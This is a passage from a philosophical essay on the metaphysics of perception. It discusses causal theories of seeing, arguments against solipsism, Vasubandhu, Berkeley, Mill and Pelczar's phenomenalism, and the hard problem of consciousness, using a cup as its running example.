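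But the argument also works in the other direction. If the brain activity alone is enough to produce the hallucination, then when a cup is present it must also produce whatever the hallucination consists in. That seems enough to account for how things look, without any need for the real cup. Martin replies that the hallucination is nothing more than a state that can't be told apart, by reflection, from seeing a cup. Things look blue to the hallucinator only in the sense that she can't distinguish her state from really seeing something blue, so the explanation still depends on what seeing is like. This is consistent, but it seems to get things backwards, because the natural explanation of why she can't tell the two experiences apart is that they are alike.

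So indirect realists and intentionalists have a slightly stronger case here, but only if the perfect hallucination is possible. The outcome matters less for idealism than one might expect. Yetter-Chappell, for example, adapts naive realism to an idealist world.

### What it takes to see a cup

Philosophers can also accept a causal theory of perception without deciding between indirect and direct realism. In *The Causal Theory of Perception*, Grice (1961) argued that causation is part of the ordinary idea of seeing something. Suppose it looks to someone as if there is a clock on the shelf, and there is one. She may still not be seeing it, because an expert could be stimulating her cortex to produce that impression, which would continue if somebody took the clock away. In another of Grice's cases, a person faces a pillar, but a mirror in between reflects a different pillar that looks similar.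 He sees the reflected pillar and not the one behind the mirror, and the obvious explanation is that the one behind the mirror has no effect on how things look to him.

Being a cause of the experience is necessary but not sufficient. The sun and the person's own eyes also help cause how the cup looks, but she does not see them. H. H. Price had suggested that we perceive only the things that, if altered, would change some of our visual impressions and not the rest. Grice replied with the example of several objects on a dark night, each lit by its own torch. Tampering with one torch would change the look of only one object, but nobody sees the torch if it is hidden. He proposed instead that the cup must be responsible for the experience in the same kind of way as a hand is responsible for how things look when someone looks at it in good light. He left the details of how this happens as "a blank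 space to be filled in by the specialist", since people knew what seeing was long before they knew about retinas.

This theory has a different purpose from the older causal theories of Descartes and Locke. Hyman, in *The Evidence of our Senses*, points out that it analyses an ordinary concept and is a version of direct realism. It also leaves room for idealism. Grice saw no obvious absurdity in first explaining "she sees the cup" in causal terms and then restating the explanation in phenomenalist terms. Even if Grice is right about what "see" means, the meaning of a word cannot settle what cups consist of.

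### A cat in an empty room

Anyone who thinks the cause is a mind-independent cup therefore has to infer it from what experience is like. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke*, Locke thought we can know that things distinct from our minds exist. He gave several reasons in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*. One was that he could remember the sun whenever he liked, but could not help seeing it if he looked at it at noon. Another was that his senses supported each other, as when someone who sees a fire can also feel its heat.

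The fact that we can't control our experience by wishing is a weaker reason to believe in an external world than it first appears. In *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*, Schwitzgebel and Moore note that a solipsist need not claim to control her experience. Schwitzgebel drew a playing card while willing it to be the queen of clubs, and got the ten of diamonds. But when he closed his eyes, he saw shifting colours that he could neither predict nor control, and few people would infer that there were coloured objects behind his eyelids. A stream of experience could contain patterns that nobody chose. The more promising question is whether some patterns make much better sense if something outside the experience produces them.

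Russell gave the best-known version of the argument that a world outside the mind explains our perceptions in *The Existence of Matter*, a chapter of his 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. A real tablecloth would explain why ten people at a dinner table all seem to see the same one, but someone who doubts that there is anything outside his own experience cannot assume that the other diners exist. Russell therefore argues only from his own experience. He sees a cat in one corner of the room and later in another. If the cat exists when he isn't looking, it walked across, but if it is only a set of appearances, it vanished and then came into existence somewhere else. The cat also gets hungry between meals, and it would be odd for its appetite to grow just as fast while it did not exist.

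A cup of coffee left steaming in an empty room is lukewarm when someone returns half an hour later, as if it had been losing heat all along. Russell admitted that it is not logically absurd to suppose that life is a long dream. But he thought the hypothesis that objects exist independently of us was simpler, and that our instinctive belief in them creates no difficulties that would justify giving it up.

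Schwitzgebel and Moore raise two difficulties. The first is that a world with billions of people and far more objects does not look simpler than one stream of experience. Russell can answer that we should minimize what we leave unexplained, not the number of things we believe in. If the coffee was there throughout, its temperature needs only one explanation, whereas a solipsist has to accept as a further fact that the coffee looks and feels exactly as it would if it had been there. The second, more serious difficulty is that people dream of hungry cats when there is no cat to be hungry. Russell replied briefly that science can explain dreams if we assume a physical world, but a solipsist can say that she, too, has a sketchy explanation of dreams.

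The cat's hunger has another drawback as evidence against idealists. Hunger is a feeling, so a hungry cat has a mind. Russell also points out that it is hard to hear someone speak without supposing that the words express a thought, but this too is evidence for a mind. Berkeley believed in other minds, so neither example would have troubled him. By contrast, the cat's movements and the cooling coffee suggest that something is going on where no person is having any experience.

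Jonathan Vogel takes the argument further. He thinks that if something behaves like a sphere, the straightforward explanation is that it is a sphere, and any other explanation will be longer. Similarly, the cup looks round from above, feels round and rolls when it tips over because it is round. This is a good reason to prefer a real cup to a demon who arranges cup-like appearances, since the demon has to make every appearance match what a cup would produce. It is a weaker reason to reject realist idealism, which also holds that something has the structure of a cup.

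### Three experiments against solipsism

Schwitzgebel and Moore thought that Russell's approach was right but that his evidence was too casual. They tested radical solipsism, the view that only a single stream of conscious experience exists, without matter, other minds or even an unconscious part of oneself. Schwitzgebel took the role of the doubter and relied only on introspection, his existing concepts, ordinary scientific reasoning and his memories of what had happened since the experiments began. If radical solipsism is true, nothing can reason or remember better than he consciously can, so he looked for evidence that something does.

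In the first experiment, a spreadsheet produced twenty numbers between 1000 and 4000, leaving out multiples of 2, 3 and 5. Schwitzgebel guessed which ones were prime, taking about two seconds over each. The spreadsheet then labelled each number as prime or not prime, and he worked out the answers by hand. He had guessed 11 of the 20 correctly, and the spreadsheet's labels matched his working for 19. When he repeated the test with Roman numerals, he guessed 13 correctly, and the spreadsheet again matched his working for 19. He later found that both of the spreadsheet's apparent errors were mistakes in his own working.

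The second experiment tested memory. Moore, who was then Schwitzgebel's graduate student, read out a list of twenty three-digit numbers twice. Schwitzgebel recalled 7 of them, and recognised 14 when the originals were mixed with twenty new ones. They repeated the test with twenty groups of three letters and a two-minute delay, and Schwitzgebel recalled 8 and recognised 18. Afterwards Moore showed him what he said were the original lists.

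Schwitzgebel had forgotten most of the items, so he could not tell by looking that the lists were the same. Moore instead told him the rules that had generated them. The numbers came from the decimal expansion of 1/2012, and the letters from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, taking every other letter. Schwitzgebel checked by hand that the lists followed these rules. They also included the items he remembered. He put the odds of so many matches arising by luck at about one in a million, even allowing for a billion possible simple rules. So the forgotten items had very probably been in the original lists too, and something other than his conscious memory had preserved them.

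In the third experiment, Schwitzgebel and Moore played 20 games of speed chess, with about five seconds for each move. Schwitzgebel tried hard to win, but Moore won 17 games and one ended in stalemate.

Luck is a poor explanation of these results, although the result with Roman numerals passes the usual statistical threshold only narrowly (p = 0.044). A solipsist would instead say that experiences follow laws of their own, one of which makes the word "prime" appear next to certain numerals. Schwitzgebel and Moore reply that such a law would be very strange. The primes 1867 and 3023 look no more alike than 1867 and 1387, which is not prime, and neither prime looks like MMCCCXXXIII, another prime. The law would have to depend on what the numerals mean, even though nobody was yet conscious of whether the numbers were prime.

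The solipsist could also say that the chess was a kind of dream. People dream of losing at chess, but in Schwitzgebel's experience the moves in such dreams are vague. He could not have consciously invented moves that surprised him and that he only later saw were clever. If an unconscious part of him invented them, then something exists besides his stream of consciousness, and radical solipsism is false. The solipsist could still accept the strange laws, but she would have to add a new one for each experiment, and scientists would normally count that heavily against a theory.

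The experiments therefore give good evidence of something beyond one person's experience, but almost none that it is non-mental. Schwitzgebel and Moore say it could be material, divine, an evil demon or an unconscious part of oneself, as long as it can host intelligence. Each test looked for reasoning or memory, which minds are good at. A physicalist can point out that the spreadsheet found the primes without having any experience, as far as anyone knows. But an idealist will say that the computer itself consists of experience, and the number of correct answers would be the same either way.

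### Comparing experience with the cup

Critics of indirect realism object that it puts a "veil of perception" between us and the world. If we are directly aware only of representations, we can never compare one with the cup itself to see whether it is accurate. The encyclopedia entry offers the indirect realist a reply. We use words to talk about things, and nobody concludes that a veil of words separates us from those things. Representations may likewise be the means by which we perceive cups. This explains how an experience could be of a cup, but we also have words for dragons, so it does not yet give us a reason to believe that cups exist.

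Grice said that if we can know about cups only by inferring causes from effects, we need general principles that connect the two, and he thought nobody had produced satisfactory ones. He did not treat this problem as a reason to give up his account of seeing, which he wanted philosophers to judge on its own merits.

We often have good evidence about things that we cannot compare with our picture of them. Seismologists worked out that the earth's outer core is liquid from the way earthquake waves travel through the planet, though nobody has seen it. They could test the idea against further readings. Someone who believes the cup exists outside her mind can likewise predict that she will see a handle if she turns it round, and she could be wrong. Each test ends in another experience, but concluding from this that we cannot know what the cup is like would repeat the bad argument that Stove called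 the Gem.

These tests can show that the cup has a certain shape, persists in a drawer and loses heat at a certain rate, because all of this affects what people will experience. But they cannot reveal the cup's intrinsic nature, what it is like in itself, just as the scales give the same reading whatever a cup consists of. The objection fails against belief in an independent cup, but it has some force against anyone who claims to have observed that the cup is non-mental.

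### Does the causal story undermine itself?

People discovered the causal account of perception through perception. Physiologists examined eyes and nerves, and physicists measured light. If the account shows that we are directly aware only of effects in our own minds, the same was true of the physiologists, and it may seem that they had no right to believe in eyes and nerves.

In 1940, Russell made a similar argument against naive realism, by which he meant the view that things are as they seem, so that grass really has the greenness we see. He argued that naive realism leads to physics, and that physics, if true, shows naive realism to be false. He concluded that naive realism is false if it is true, and is therefore false. Keller and Westphal (2015), in *What Does Russell's Argument Against Naive Realism Prove?*, agree with an earlier critic, Hiram McLendon, that "leads to" is ambiguous.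 Physicists started out as naive realists, but Russell's argument is valid only if physics follows logically from naive realism, which it does not.

Westphal suspects that the real problem is for those who use physics to show that things are not as they seem. He argues that physics can be true only if the observations behind it are true. Nobody could establish that gases expand when heated without seeing it happen, or read an instrument without seeing that it shows a 5 rather than a 6. So physics presupposes that things are as they seem, and if it also implies that they are not, it refutes itself. Keller disagrees, because she thinks physics and naive realism are compatible.

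Westphal's argument requires too much of observation. A physicist must be right about where the pointer is, but not about whether its redness is just as it looks. A colour-blind person, for example, can read a dial. Physicists can therefore rely on some of our ordinary beliefs about the world while they correct the rest.

Whether the causal story is viciously circular depends on its purpose. If someone offers optics and physiology as proof of a world outside experience, the circle is vicious, because a person who doubts that world also doubts that there are eyes and light waves. But Russell's argument about the cat started from patterns in his own experience, rather than from physiology, and concluded that independent objects explain them best. Once we have accepted such objects on those grounds, we can study eyes and brains like anything else, and ask whether creatures with our senses could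 find out about cups. If the signals from the eye had turned out to be unrelated to the shapes in front of it, we would have had strong reason to doubt our belief in the cup. The causal story is therefore a harmless consistency check, and a mildly encouraging one, though a false theory can be consistent too.

Sceptics often rely on the same science. Maitzen quotes W. V. Quine's remark that "sceptical doubts are scientific doubts". We know that a straight stick looks bent in water only because we know that water doesn't bend sticks. The argument from hallucination likewise depends on a claim about brains. If the argument showed that we have no good evidence for anything outside experience, we would have no good evidence for that claim either.

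The point about brains applies to physicalists as well. *Idealist implications of contemporary science* discusses a theory in brain science that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and infers their hidden causes. The paper argues that brains and skulls must then be hidden causes too, as hidden as anything else. This seems right, and a physicalist can accept it if she treats her brain, like the cup, as something she infers rather than knows directly. The inference to the cup may even be safer, since most people have seen many cups but never their own brain.

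A realist idealist can run the same consistency check with the same result, because she accepts that the light, the eye and the brain exist whether or not we observe them, and that they affect one another as scientists say they do. Anti-realist idealists have more to explain, because nobody perceives most of the causal chain from the glaze to the optic nerve.

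## If there is only experience, what keeps the world in order?

A cup on a desk looks round from above and roughly rectangular from the side. Someone who closes her eyes and picks it up feels the curve she has just seen. The cup will still be there tomorrow unless somebody moves it, and a visitor will see it too, from the angle that matches where he is standing. If the cup exists outside everyone's experience, that one object explains all of this. An idealist needs another explanation, or a reason why none is needed.

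The order in our experience is hardest to explain for anti-realist idealists, who hold that there is no cup behind the appearances. Realist idealists can say that the same cup affects everyone who looks at it.

### Dreams and shared illusions

Vasubandhu, an Indian Buddhist of the Yogacara school who lived in about the fourth or fifth century, took up the problem in his *Twenty Verses*, a short poem with his own prose commentary. He defends the claim that everything in the ordinary world is what Silk (2016), in *Materials Toward the Study of Vasubandhu’s Viṁśikā (I)*, translates as "Manifestation-Only". Vasubandhu compares us to people with an eye disease who see hairs that are not there. His imagined opponent immediately raises four objections, which we can put in terms of the cup:

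- **Place.** Why does the cup appear on the desk and not everywhere?
- **Time.** Why does it appear there at some times and not always?
- **Other people.** Why does everyone in the room see it, when only the person with the eye disease sees the hairs?
- **Practical effect.** Why does the cup hold a drink that relieves thirst, when a drink in a dream does not?

Vasubandhu answers the questions about place and time with dreams. A dreamer sees a village or a grove in a particular place and at a particular time, although neither is there. He answers the question about practical effects with the example of a wet dream, in which an imagined partner has a real physical result.

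To explain how different people can experience the same world, Vasubandhu needs an illusion that many share, and he finds one in Buddhist accounts of rebirth. Hungry ghosts, beings who suffer for their past greed, all see a river of pus where there is none, because they are undergoing the results of similar deeds. The condemned in hell all see the same guardians in the same place and suffer at their hands. Vasubandhu argues that these guardians cannot be real inhabitants of hell, because they do not suffer there, and if they were burning on the hot iron floor they could not torture anyone else.

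The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Vasubandhu explains that these replies need only one counterexample to each objection, because the opponent claims that mere appearances could never behave as the cup does. The dreams are good counterexamples, but the ghosts and guardians can persuade only an opponent who already believes in them, and they are Vasubandhu's only examples of an illusion that many people share.

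He then uses the guardians to argue against matter. The opponent suggests that the deeds of the condemned produce physical guardians that move about and frighten them. Vasubandhu asks why we should add anything physical. Both agree that a deed leaves a trace in the mind of the person who did it, much as a scent stays in cloth. If the trace and the suffering are both in the mind, it is simpler to keep the whole process there. Buddhists of his time generally thought that past deeds shaped the whole world people are born into, so he could have made the same argument about ordinary objects, such as a cup.

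For someone who does not believe that deeds shape the world, however, the physical cup helps explain why people's views of it agree, because its shape determines how it looks from every side. Without it, the traces in one person's mind must produce the look of the cup from the door, the traces in another's must produce its look from the window, and the two must keep matching as people move about. Vasubandhu does allow minds to affect one another directly, which is how he explains why a good teacher can improve a pupil and how a butcher can kill a ram although neither has a body. But he gives no rule by which such influences would keep everyone's view of the cup in agreement.

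His other main argument is that the idea of objects outside the mind makes no sense. If the cup exists outside the mind, he says, it must be a single whole, many separate atoms, or atoms joined together. Nobody perceives a whole apart from its parts, and nobody perceives atoms one by one. As for joined atoms, suppose six of them surround a seventh. If each touches a different side, the seventh has six parts, so it is not an atom in the sense of something without parts. If it has no sides, all seven are in the same place, and a heap of atoms is no bigger than a single atom.

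This was a serious difficulty for the atomists Vasubandhu was attacking. But a thing can have a left and a right side without being made of two smaller things joined together, and particles can form a solid cup by attracting and repelling one another across a distance. The argument is also awkward for Vasubandhu, because a blue patch in a person's visual field has a left and a right side too.

The dispute about whether Yogacara is idealist extends to Vasubandhu's *Twenty Verses*. Kellner and Taber (2014) defend the idealist reading in *Studies in Yogācāra-Vijñānavāda idealism I*. On either reading, Vasubandhu needed something to coordinate many streams of experience.

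### Berkeley's God

Berkeley thought that a single mind did this. In the *Treatise* he argues roughly as follows:

1. When I open my eyes in daylight, I cannot choose what I see, so my will does not produce these ideas.
2. Ideas are passive, so they cannot produce one another.
3. Something must produce them, and there is no matter to do it.
4. Therefore another mind produces them.

He adds that the ideas we get through our senses are steadier and more orderly than those we imagine, and infers that their author is wise and good. The laws of nature are the regular ways in which God gives us ideas. The sight of steam is a sign by which God lets people know that the coffee will burn their tongues, not the cause of the burn. The cup in the drawer exists even when nobody else perceives it, because God does.

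Berkeley can therefore explain why the cup looks the same tomorrow and why the visitor sees it too. On his view, our experiences fit together because God planned them, just as the parts of a drawing fit together because one person planned it. But to give every observer the right ideas, God must have the whole cup in mind, down to the rate at which the coffee cools, so the complexity has moved from the physical world into God's mind. Chalmers points out that if something behind appearances causes them, there is some pressure to say that it is the physical world.

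Berkeley's account of what God perceives also raises a problem. In the *Dialogues*, Philonous says that God has no sensations like ours and knows what pain is without ever feeling it. But for Berkeley, a cup's cool, smooth feel is part of the cup, so if God has no such feelings, the cup he keeps in the drawer is not quite the one people see and touch. Berkeley can reply that God knows which ideas he would give to anyone who opened the drawer. But then the cup's existence depends on what people would experience, and someone might wonder whether God is necessary.

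### Permanent possibilities

John Stuart Mill took this step in his 1865 book on the Scottish philosopher William Hamilton. He defined matter as "a Permanent Possibility of Sensation". On this view, saying that there is a cup in the drawer means that certain sensations are available. For example, anyone who opened the drawer would see something blue, and anyone who reached in would feel something smooth. The sensations come and go, but the possibility lasts as long as the cup does. Riley (2023), in *Michael Pelczar, Phenomenalism*, stresses that Mill did not replace God with any other hidden source of sensations. Mill said that he believed in matter in this sense, "and so do all Berkeleians", but not in any other.

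According to Mill, people notice that possibilities of sensation persist when nobody is having the sensations, and so come to believe in something further that underlies them. He also thought nature keeps changing when nobody is looking. If a fire goes out while everyone in the house is asleep, the possibility of feeling its warmth ends. When coffee cools in an empty room, one set of possible sensations replaces another.

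This account handles unperceived things better than one might expect. The phenomenalist does not have to say that the cup vanishes when the drawer shuts, or that somebody must be watching it. She can also answer Vasubandhu's question about other people, since two people can share a possibility without sharing any sensations.

### Translating the cup into experience

In the first half of the twentieth century, phenomenalists tried to make Mill's idea precise by treating it as a claim about meaning. They held that any statement about a physical thing is equivalent to some statement about the experiences people have or would have. In 1948 Roderick Chisholm raised an objection that many philosophers thought fatal. *Factual Phenomenalism* (Bolender, 1998) explains it using a doorknob, but it applies equally well to a cup.

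Suppose Ann is at her desk. C. I. Lewis, whom Chisholm was criticising, would say that "There is a cup in front of Ann" entails something like this: if Ann seemed to see a cup, and seemed to herself to be reaching for it, she would in all probability have the feeling of touching one. Chisholm's argument is then:

1. If one statement entails another, it still does so when we add any further information.
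2. Suppose we add that Ann's arms are paralysed and that she hallucinates moving them.
3. There could still be a cup in front of her, but she could seem to see it and seem to reach for it with little chance of feeling it.
4. Therefore "There is a cup in front of Ann" does not entail the statement about her experience.

Similarly, a red book might not look red under a strong blue light. The phenomenalist's natural reply is to translate a longer statement, such as "There is a cup in front of Ann, and she is not paralysed". But paralysis is a physical condition, so the phenomenalist must translate that into experience as well, and she will run into the same difficulty because each repair introduces another physical term.

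Wilfrid Sellars, another American philosopher, added in the 1960s that the regularities in a person's sensations depend on her surroundings. Ann can expect a blue look when she turns her head to the left only because she is sitting at this desk, with working eyes and the light on. People know which sensations to expect because they already know about desks, lamps and eyes. Phenomenalists hoped to find laws of experience first and build the physical world from them, but Sellars doubted that such laws existed.

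Chisholm's argument defeats the claim that every statement about a cup can be translated into statements about experience. Bolender thinks phenomenalists should give up that claim and keep the rest of their view. He compares them to materialists, who once hoped to match each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state. When Hilary Putnam suggested that a creature with a very different body might also feel pain, many materialists retreated to a weaker claim called supervenience, under which two things exactly alike physically must be exactly alike mentally. Supervenience requires no translation. Bolender's phenomenalist equivalent is that two possible worlds with all the same truths about experience, including truths about what people would experience, must have all the same physical truths.

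Ann's paralysis is no longer a problem, because a world where she is paralysed also differs in many other experiences that people have or could have, such as those of a doctor examining her arms. The drawback is that no limited stretch of experience guarantees that the cup exists. Bolender imagines a voice that correctly predicts a series of absurd events, including chicks with miniature umbrellas climbing out of a hole in the ground, and then announces that there have never been any physical objects. He thinks this ought to shake anyone's confidence in them, so that only the complete record of experience would settle whether there is a cup.

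But supervenience only says that two sets of truths go together. A phenomenalist should also be able to say why they do.

### Pelczar's potentials

In *Defending Phenomenalism*, Michael Pelczar (2019) answers that the physical facts are facts about experience. His theory rests on three claims. The first is that conscious experience does not reduce to anything more basic. The second is that any possible world with all the mental features of ours also has all its physical features. The third is that the relevant mental features are pure potentials for experience, which do not exist in virtue of anything else.

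The cup, then, is a potential for experiences of a cup. Pelczar compares this potential to an atom's potential to decay, which, as far as anyone knows, is a basic fact about the atom. A wine glass's potential to shatter is different because it depends on how the glass's atoms are arranged. Pelczar asks us to imagine a dark world where objects occasionally light up for no further reason, and then to replace each flash with an experience. The result is a vast number of potentials, a few of which are realized.

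His theory also needs to exclude hallucinated cups, which involve potentials for experience too. Pelczar says that a potential for dreaming of a gold brick is not a gold brick, and that only potentials for experiences that "cohere" with all the other potential experiences count as physical things. An experience coheres if it is related to the rest as a person's waking experiences are related to each other, not as her dreams are related to her waking life. If Ann hallucinates a cup, she may see it clearly, but her hand would pass through it and a visitor would not see it.

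This definition explains coherence by example, and Pelczar accepts that a complete theory would need something more exact. But it draws the distinction correctly, even when everyone in a room hallucinates the same cup, because later experiences, such as those of someone who watches a recording, would not fit.

The most obvious counterexample to the second claim is a world like the one in the film *The Matrix*. A supercomputer feeds brains in vats the same experiences we have, but there are no cups or trees, only a barren planet. Pelczar agrees that such a world is possible but argues that it differs from ours mentally, because someone there could see the vats. Our world lacks that potential for experience, assuming we are not in vats ourselves. A device might hide the vats, but people could still see them if it broke down. And if a law of nature made the vats invisible, there would still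 be experiences that people would have if not for that law.

Pelczar says much the same about things too small to see. Imagine a world where water looks and behaves as it does here but does not consist of molecules, and where scientists get all the same results as ours. He says that either something is deceiving them, a peculiar law of nature is producing misleading results, or their instruments are going wrong by a gigantic fluke. In each case, certain experiences would occur if not for the deception, the law or the fluke, and our world lacks those potentials for experience.

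These replies show that such worlds are harder to describe than critics assumed, but they depend on counting very remote potentials, including ones that could become actual only if a law of nature failed. A realist will say that Pelczar has found a potential for every physical difference because physical things give rise to potentials. On this view, people would see vats if the hiding device broke because the vats were already there. Both theories predict a perfect match between potentials and things, so the match is not evidence that the potentials are the things.

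Pelczar also says that his theory escapes Chisholm's argument because, unlike Lewis, he does not define potentials by "if" statements about experience. He is right, but this makes potentials harder to specify. To say which potential the cup is, he has to call it a potential for experiences as of a cup, and that description does not explain what a cup is in terms of experience alone.

### Is the order a coincidence?

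Chalmers thinks the most important objection to phenomenalism is that it cannot explain why our experiences fit together. A table looks one way from here, would look a related way from across the room, and will look a related way tomorrow. Most people say that one table causes all these experiences. A phenomenalist cannot say this, because she thinks the table consists of the possible experiences. If nothing else explains them, each is a basic fact, and it is an extraordinary coincidence that they fit together.

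We can describe the cup in one line, as a cylinder eight centimetres wide and ten tall with a handle on one side. That description, along with the way light travels, determines how the cup looks from every point in the room. Someone who begins with the cup's appearances has to accept a separate one for each point and each kind of lighting, as well as the feel of the cup from every direction.

Pelczar has two replies. The first is that potentials explain each other. The Mississippi delta formed because the river dropped silt there over thousands of years. A phenomenalist can accept this, but adds that the river, the silt and the delta are all potentials for experience. Pelczar explains agreement between people in the same way. When two people play catch, the ball looks bigger to one as it looks smaller to the other, because it moves between them, light from it reaches their eyes, and their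 brains respond. For Pelczar, the ball, the light and the brains are also potentials.

So phenomenalists can accept every scientific explanation. But these explanations start with objects such as rivers and balls, which phenomenalists take to be orderly bundles of potential experiences. The explanations show how one bundle leads to another without explaining why there are bundles at all.

Chalmers reports that Pelczar argued in his 2015 book that a relatively small set of basic potentials, those that make up the laws of nature and the starting conditions, fixes all the others. Chalmers answers that this set is still enormous, since it includes the fact that the laws of physics seem to hold wherever anyone looks. Physicists can state a law about mass in a few symbols, but nobody has stated it in terms of how things would look and feel, and any such statement would be extremely long.

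The other reply concerns whether potentials can be basic. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong insisted that a power must belong to something, and that it must depend on what that thing is like apart from its powers. Pelczar replies with the example of radon, a radioactive gas whose atoms each have about a 50 per cent chance of decaying within four days. He imagines a world where the chance is 90 per cent but where, by a huge fluke, only half the atoms decay in that time. The same things happen in both worlds, but the potentials differ. So the potentials do not depend on what actually happens, and as far as physicists know they do not depend on anything else about the atoms either.

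This is a good answer to Armstrong, but it does not answer Chalmers's objection, which is about how well the potentials fit together. The same number describes every radon atom, and each atom decays independently of the others. If atoms in sealed jars on different continents always decayed in step, physicists would look for something connecting the jars rather than accept this as a basic fact about each atom. Ann's potential experiences of the cup are likewise in step with each other and with everyone else's.

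According to Chalmers, Pelczar concedes that this complexity is a disadvantage but thinks that theories with a separate world behind experience have worse ones. In the 2019 paper, the problem for these rival theories is consciousness. Pelczar wants a theory on which the world is fundamentally of one kind, and on which a physical copy of our world could have existed without any experience. Materialists have to give up the second claim and dualists the first. Phenomenalists can keep both, because potentials for experience can exist without ever becoming actual. How much coincidence we should accept in exchange depends on how badly physicalists do at explaining consciousness.

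Riley thinks that Pelczar should never have joined the contest to explain why experience is orderly. On his reading of Mill, phenomenalists observe the order without claiming to explain it, and regard the search for its source as a delusion. Bolender's paper contains a partial defence of this attitude. Someone who infers that the cup will look blue tomorrow can wait and check, and the many such inferences that have turned out right support the rest. Nobody can check an inference to something that no experience could reveal, so inferences of this kind never have the same support.

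This is a reason to be less sure that a mind-independent cup exists than that the cup will look blue tomorrow. But people also want a theory to explain things. If they wanted only to avoid error, they would infer nothing. Someone who refuses to ask why the cup feels the way it looks is consistent but leaves a striking fact about experience unexplained.

### Before there was anyone to look

Geologists say that the earth formed about four and a half billion years ago, when presumably nobody was there to experience it. In *After Finitude* (2006), Quentin Meillassoux uses such facts to argue against all philosophers who think that we can never consider the world apart from its relation to a mind. These philosophers will accept the geologists' date but add, if only tacitly, "for us". Meillassoux thinks that this addition destroys the meaning of the statement, which is about a time before there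 was any "us" for things to appear to.

Not every idealist has this problem. Buddhists traditionally hold that living beings have been dying and being reborn without beginning, so Vasubandhu would not have accepted that there was a time before minds. Berkeley appeals to God. In his *Dialogues*, Hylas asks how the biblical creation could have happened before there were people, and Philonous answers that things were always in God's mind and became perceptible to other minds at the creation.

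Phenomenalists have more difficulty. They can say that if someone had been on the young earth, she would have seen molten rock, just as someone who opened the drawer would see the cup. Meillassoux denies that the cases are alike, because the cup is unseen in a world where people see things, whereas the young earth existed before there was any seeing at all. But it is not obvious why this difference matters. If it makes sense to say what someone would have seen in an unopened drawer, it seems to make sense to say the same of an unvisited planet.

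Pelczar's version is stronger because his potentials do not need observers. He thinks a physical copy of our world could exist without ever containing any experience, so a few billion years without experience should not trouble him. He can also date the young earth the same way he explains the delta. The potentials that make up the ancient rock led by natural law to those that make up the rock geologists now examine.

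But this answer makes the explanatory objection worse. Pelczar says that every feature of the world except conscious experience is a potential or something similar. So until the first creature felt something, there were only potentials. For billions of years one set of unrealised possibilities gave way to another, exactly as if a hot planet were slowly cooling. This is not contradictory, but the ordinary explanation, that there really was such a planet, seems much better.

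Kant had a related view of the past. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he wrote that events before his own lifetime are real in the sense that experience, if we extended it backwards from the present according to laws, would lead to them. A Kantian can add that Meillassoux has confused the question of when things happened with the question of whether time itself depends on how minds represent things. Geologists are right about how long the earth existed before people, but their dates answer only the first question. Meillassoux replies that a mind can represent things only if it belongs to a living body, and that bodies appeared at a certain date. If time exists only through minds, he asks, how could minds have come into being in time?

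Lines of longitude give the Kantian some support. Astronomers and navigators chose Greenwich as the starting point in the nineteenth century, yet ancient Rome lay about twelve degrees east of it. People made the system, and it applies even to places and times where nobody had heard of it. Time is far more basic than longitude, but the comparison shows that something can depend on us and still apply to the world before we existed.

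It works because Rome was there before anyone drew the lines. Kant can accept this, since he believed in things in themselves. A phenomenalist thinks that nothing lies behind possible experience, and so has nothing that corresponds to Rome.

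## Why is consciousness a difficulty for physicalism?

Physicalists can explain why everyone's views of the cup agree, which phenomenalists struggle to do. But physicalists have trouble explaining the experience itself. They hold that seeing blue consists in brain activity, and critics think this leaves out what it is like to see blue. Many recent idealists began with that doubt.

### The hard problem

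In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) separated the hard part of explaining consciousness from the easier parts. A person looking at a blue cup can tell it from a green one, remember its colour the next day and say "It's blue." To explain any of these abilities, scientists need to find the mechanism that produces it. For memory, that means finding what in the brain stores a trace of the cup and retrieves it later. Chalmers calls these the "easy problems" because researchers know what sort of answer they are looking for, even if finding it may take another century.

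The hard problem is to explain why brain processes come with experience. Even if neuroscientists knew exactly how the brain distinguishes blue from green, stores the difference and reports it aloud, they could still ask why these processes feel like anything to the person, and why blue looks the way it does rather than the way green does. Chalmers (2002) argues in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* that we explain a function by finding what performs it, but that an experience is more than the performance of a function.

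This might only mean that we lack an explanation. People could not explain lightning for most of history, though it was physical all along. To refute physicalism, critics must argue from this gap in our understanding to a conclusion about what experience is. Two thought experiments are meant to do this.

### Mary's room

In 1982 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a woman named Mary who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and television. She knows every physical fact, including everything in a completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology. So she knows which light a blue cup reflects and what happens in the brain of anyone who looks at it. In Jackson's example, she then leaves the room, sees a ripe tomato and learns what red is like. The example would work equally well with a blue cup.

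Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, states the argument like this:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. But some things about other people are still unknown to her at that point, since she finds one of them out when she leaves the room.
3. Therefore there are truths about other people that physicalists leave out.

Jackson's argument concerns what Mary learns about other people's experiences, because nobody could have known facts about her own experience of red before she had it. People outside her room had been seeing red all along, and she finds out what that was like for them only when she sees it herself. Jackson adds that her powers of imagination don't matter. Perhaps she could have imagined red, but if physicalism were true she wouldn't have needed to, because she would already have known what seeing it is like.

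Knut Nordby, a Norwegian scientist, was something like a real-life Mary. He studied the physiology of colour vision although his eyes had no cones, the cells that detect colour.

Paul Churchland objected that the same argument would refute dualism. If a dualist lectured Mary on television about non-physical qualities, she would still learn something on leaving the room. Jackson replied that black-and-white lectures could teach her all of physics but not everything about such qualities. This answers Churchland, but it shows that the first premise assumes people can learn every physical fact from lectures. A physicalist could say that what seeing red is like is a physical fact that people can fully grasp only by being in the right brain state.

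### Zombies

The zombies in philosophy are not the ones in films. A philosophical zombie is a molecule-for-molecule copy of a conscious person that has no experience at all. It looks at the cup, says "What a lovely blue" and reaches for the handle, but there is nothing it is like to be it. Chalmers uses zombies in this argument:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
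3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, consciousness is non-physical.
4. Therefore consciousness is non-physical.

Zombies are "conceivable" if we find no contradiction in the idea of them, however carefully we think about it. They are "metaphysically possible" if they could have existed, even if the laws of nature would have had to be different. Chalmers doesn't think that zombies exist, or that they could exist under our laws. The third premise follows from the physicalist view that physical facts make up experience, as threads make up a cloth. Anyone who copies all the threads and their arrangement has copied the cloth. If physical facts make up experience in the same way, a complete physical copy of a person must have that person's experience.

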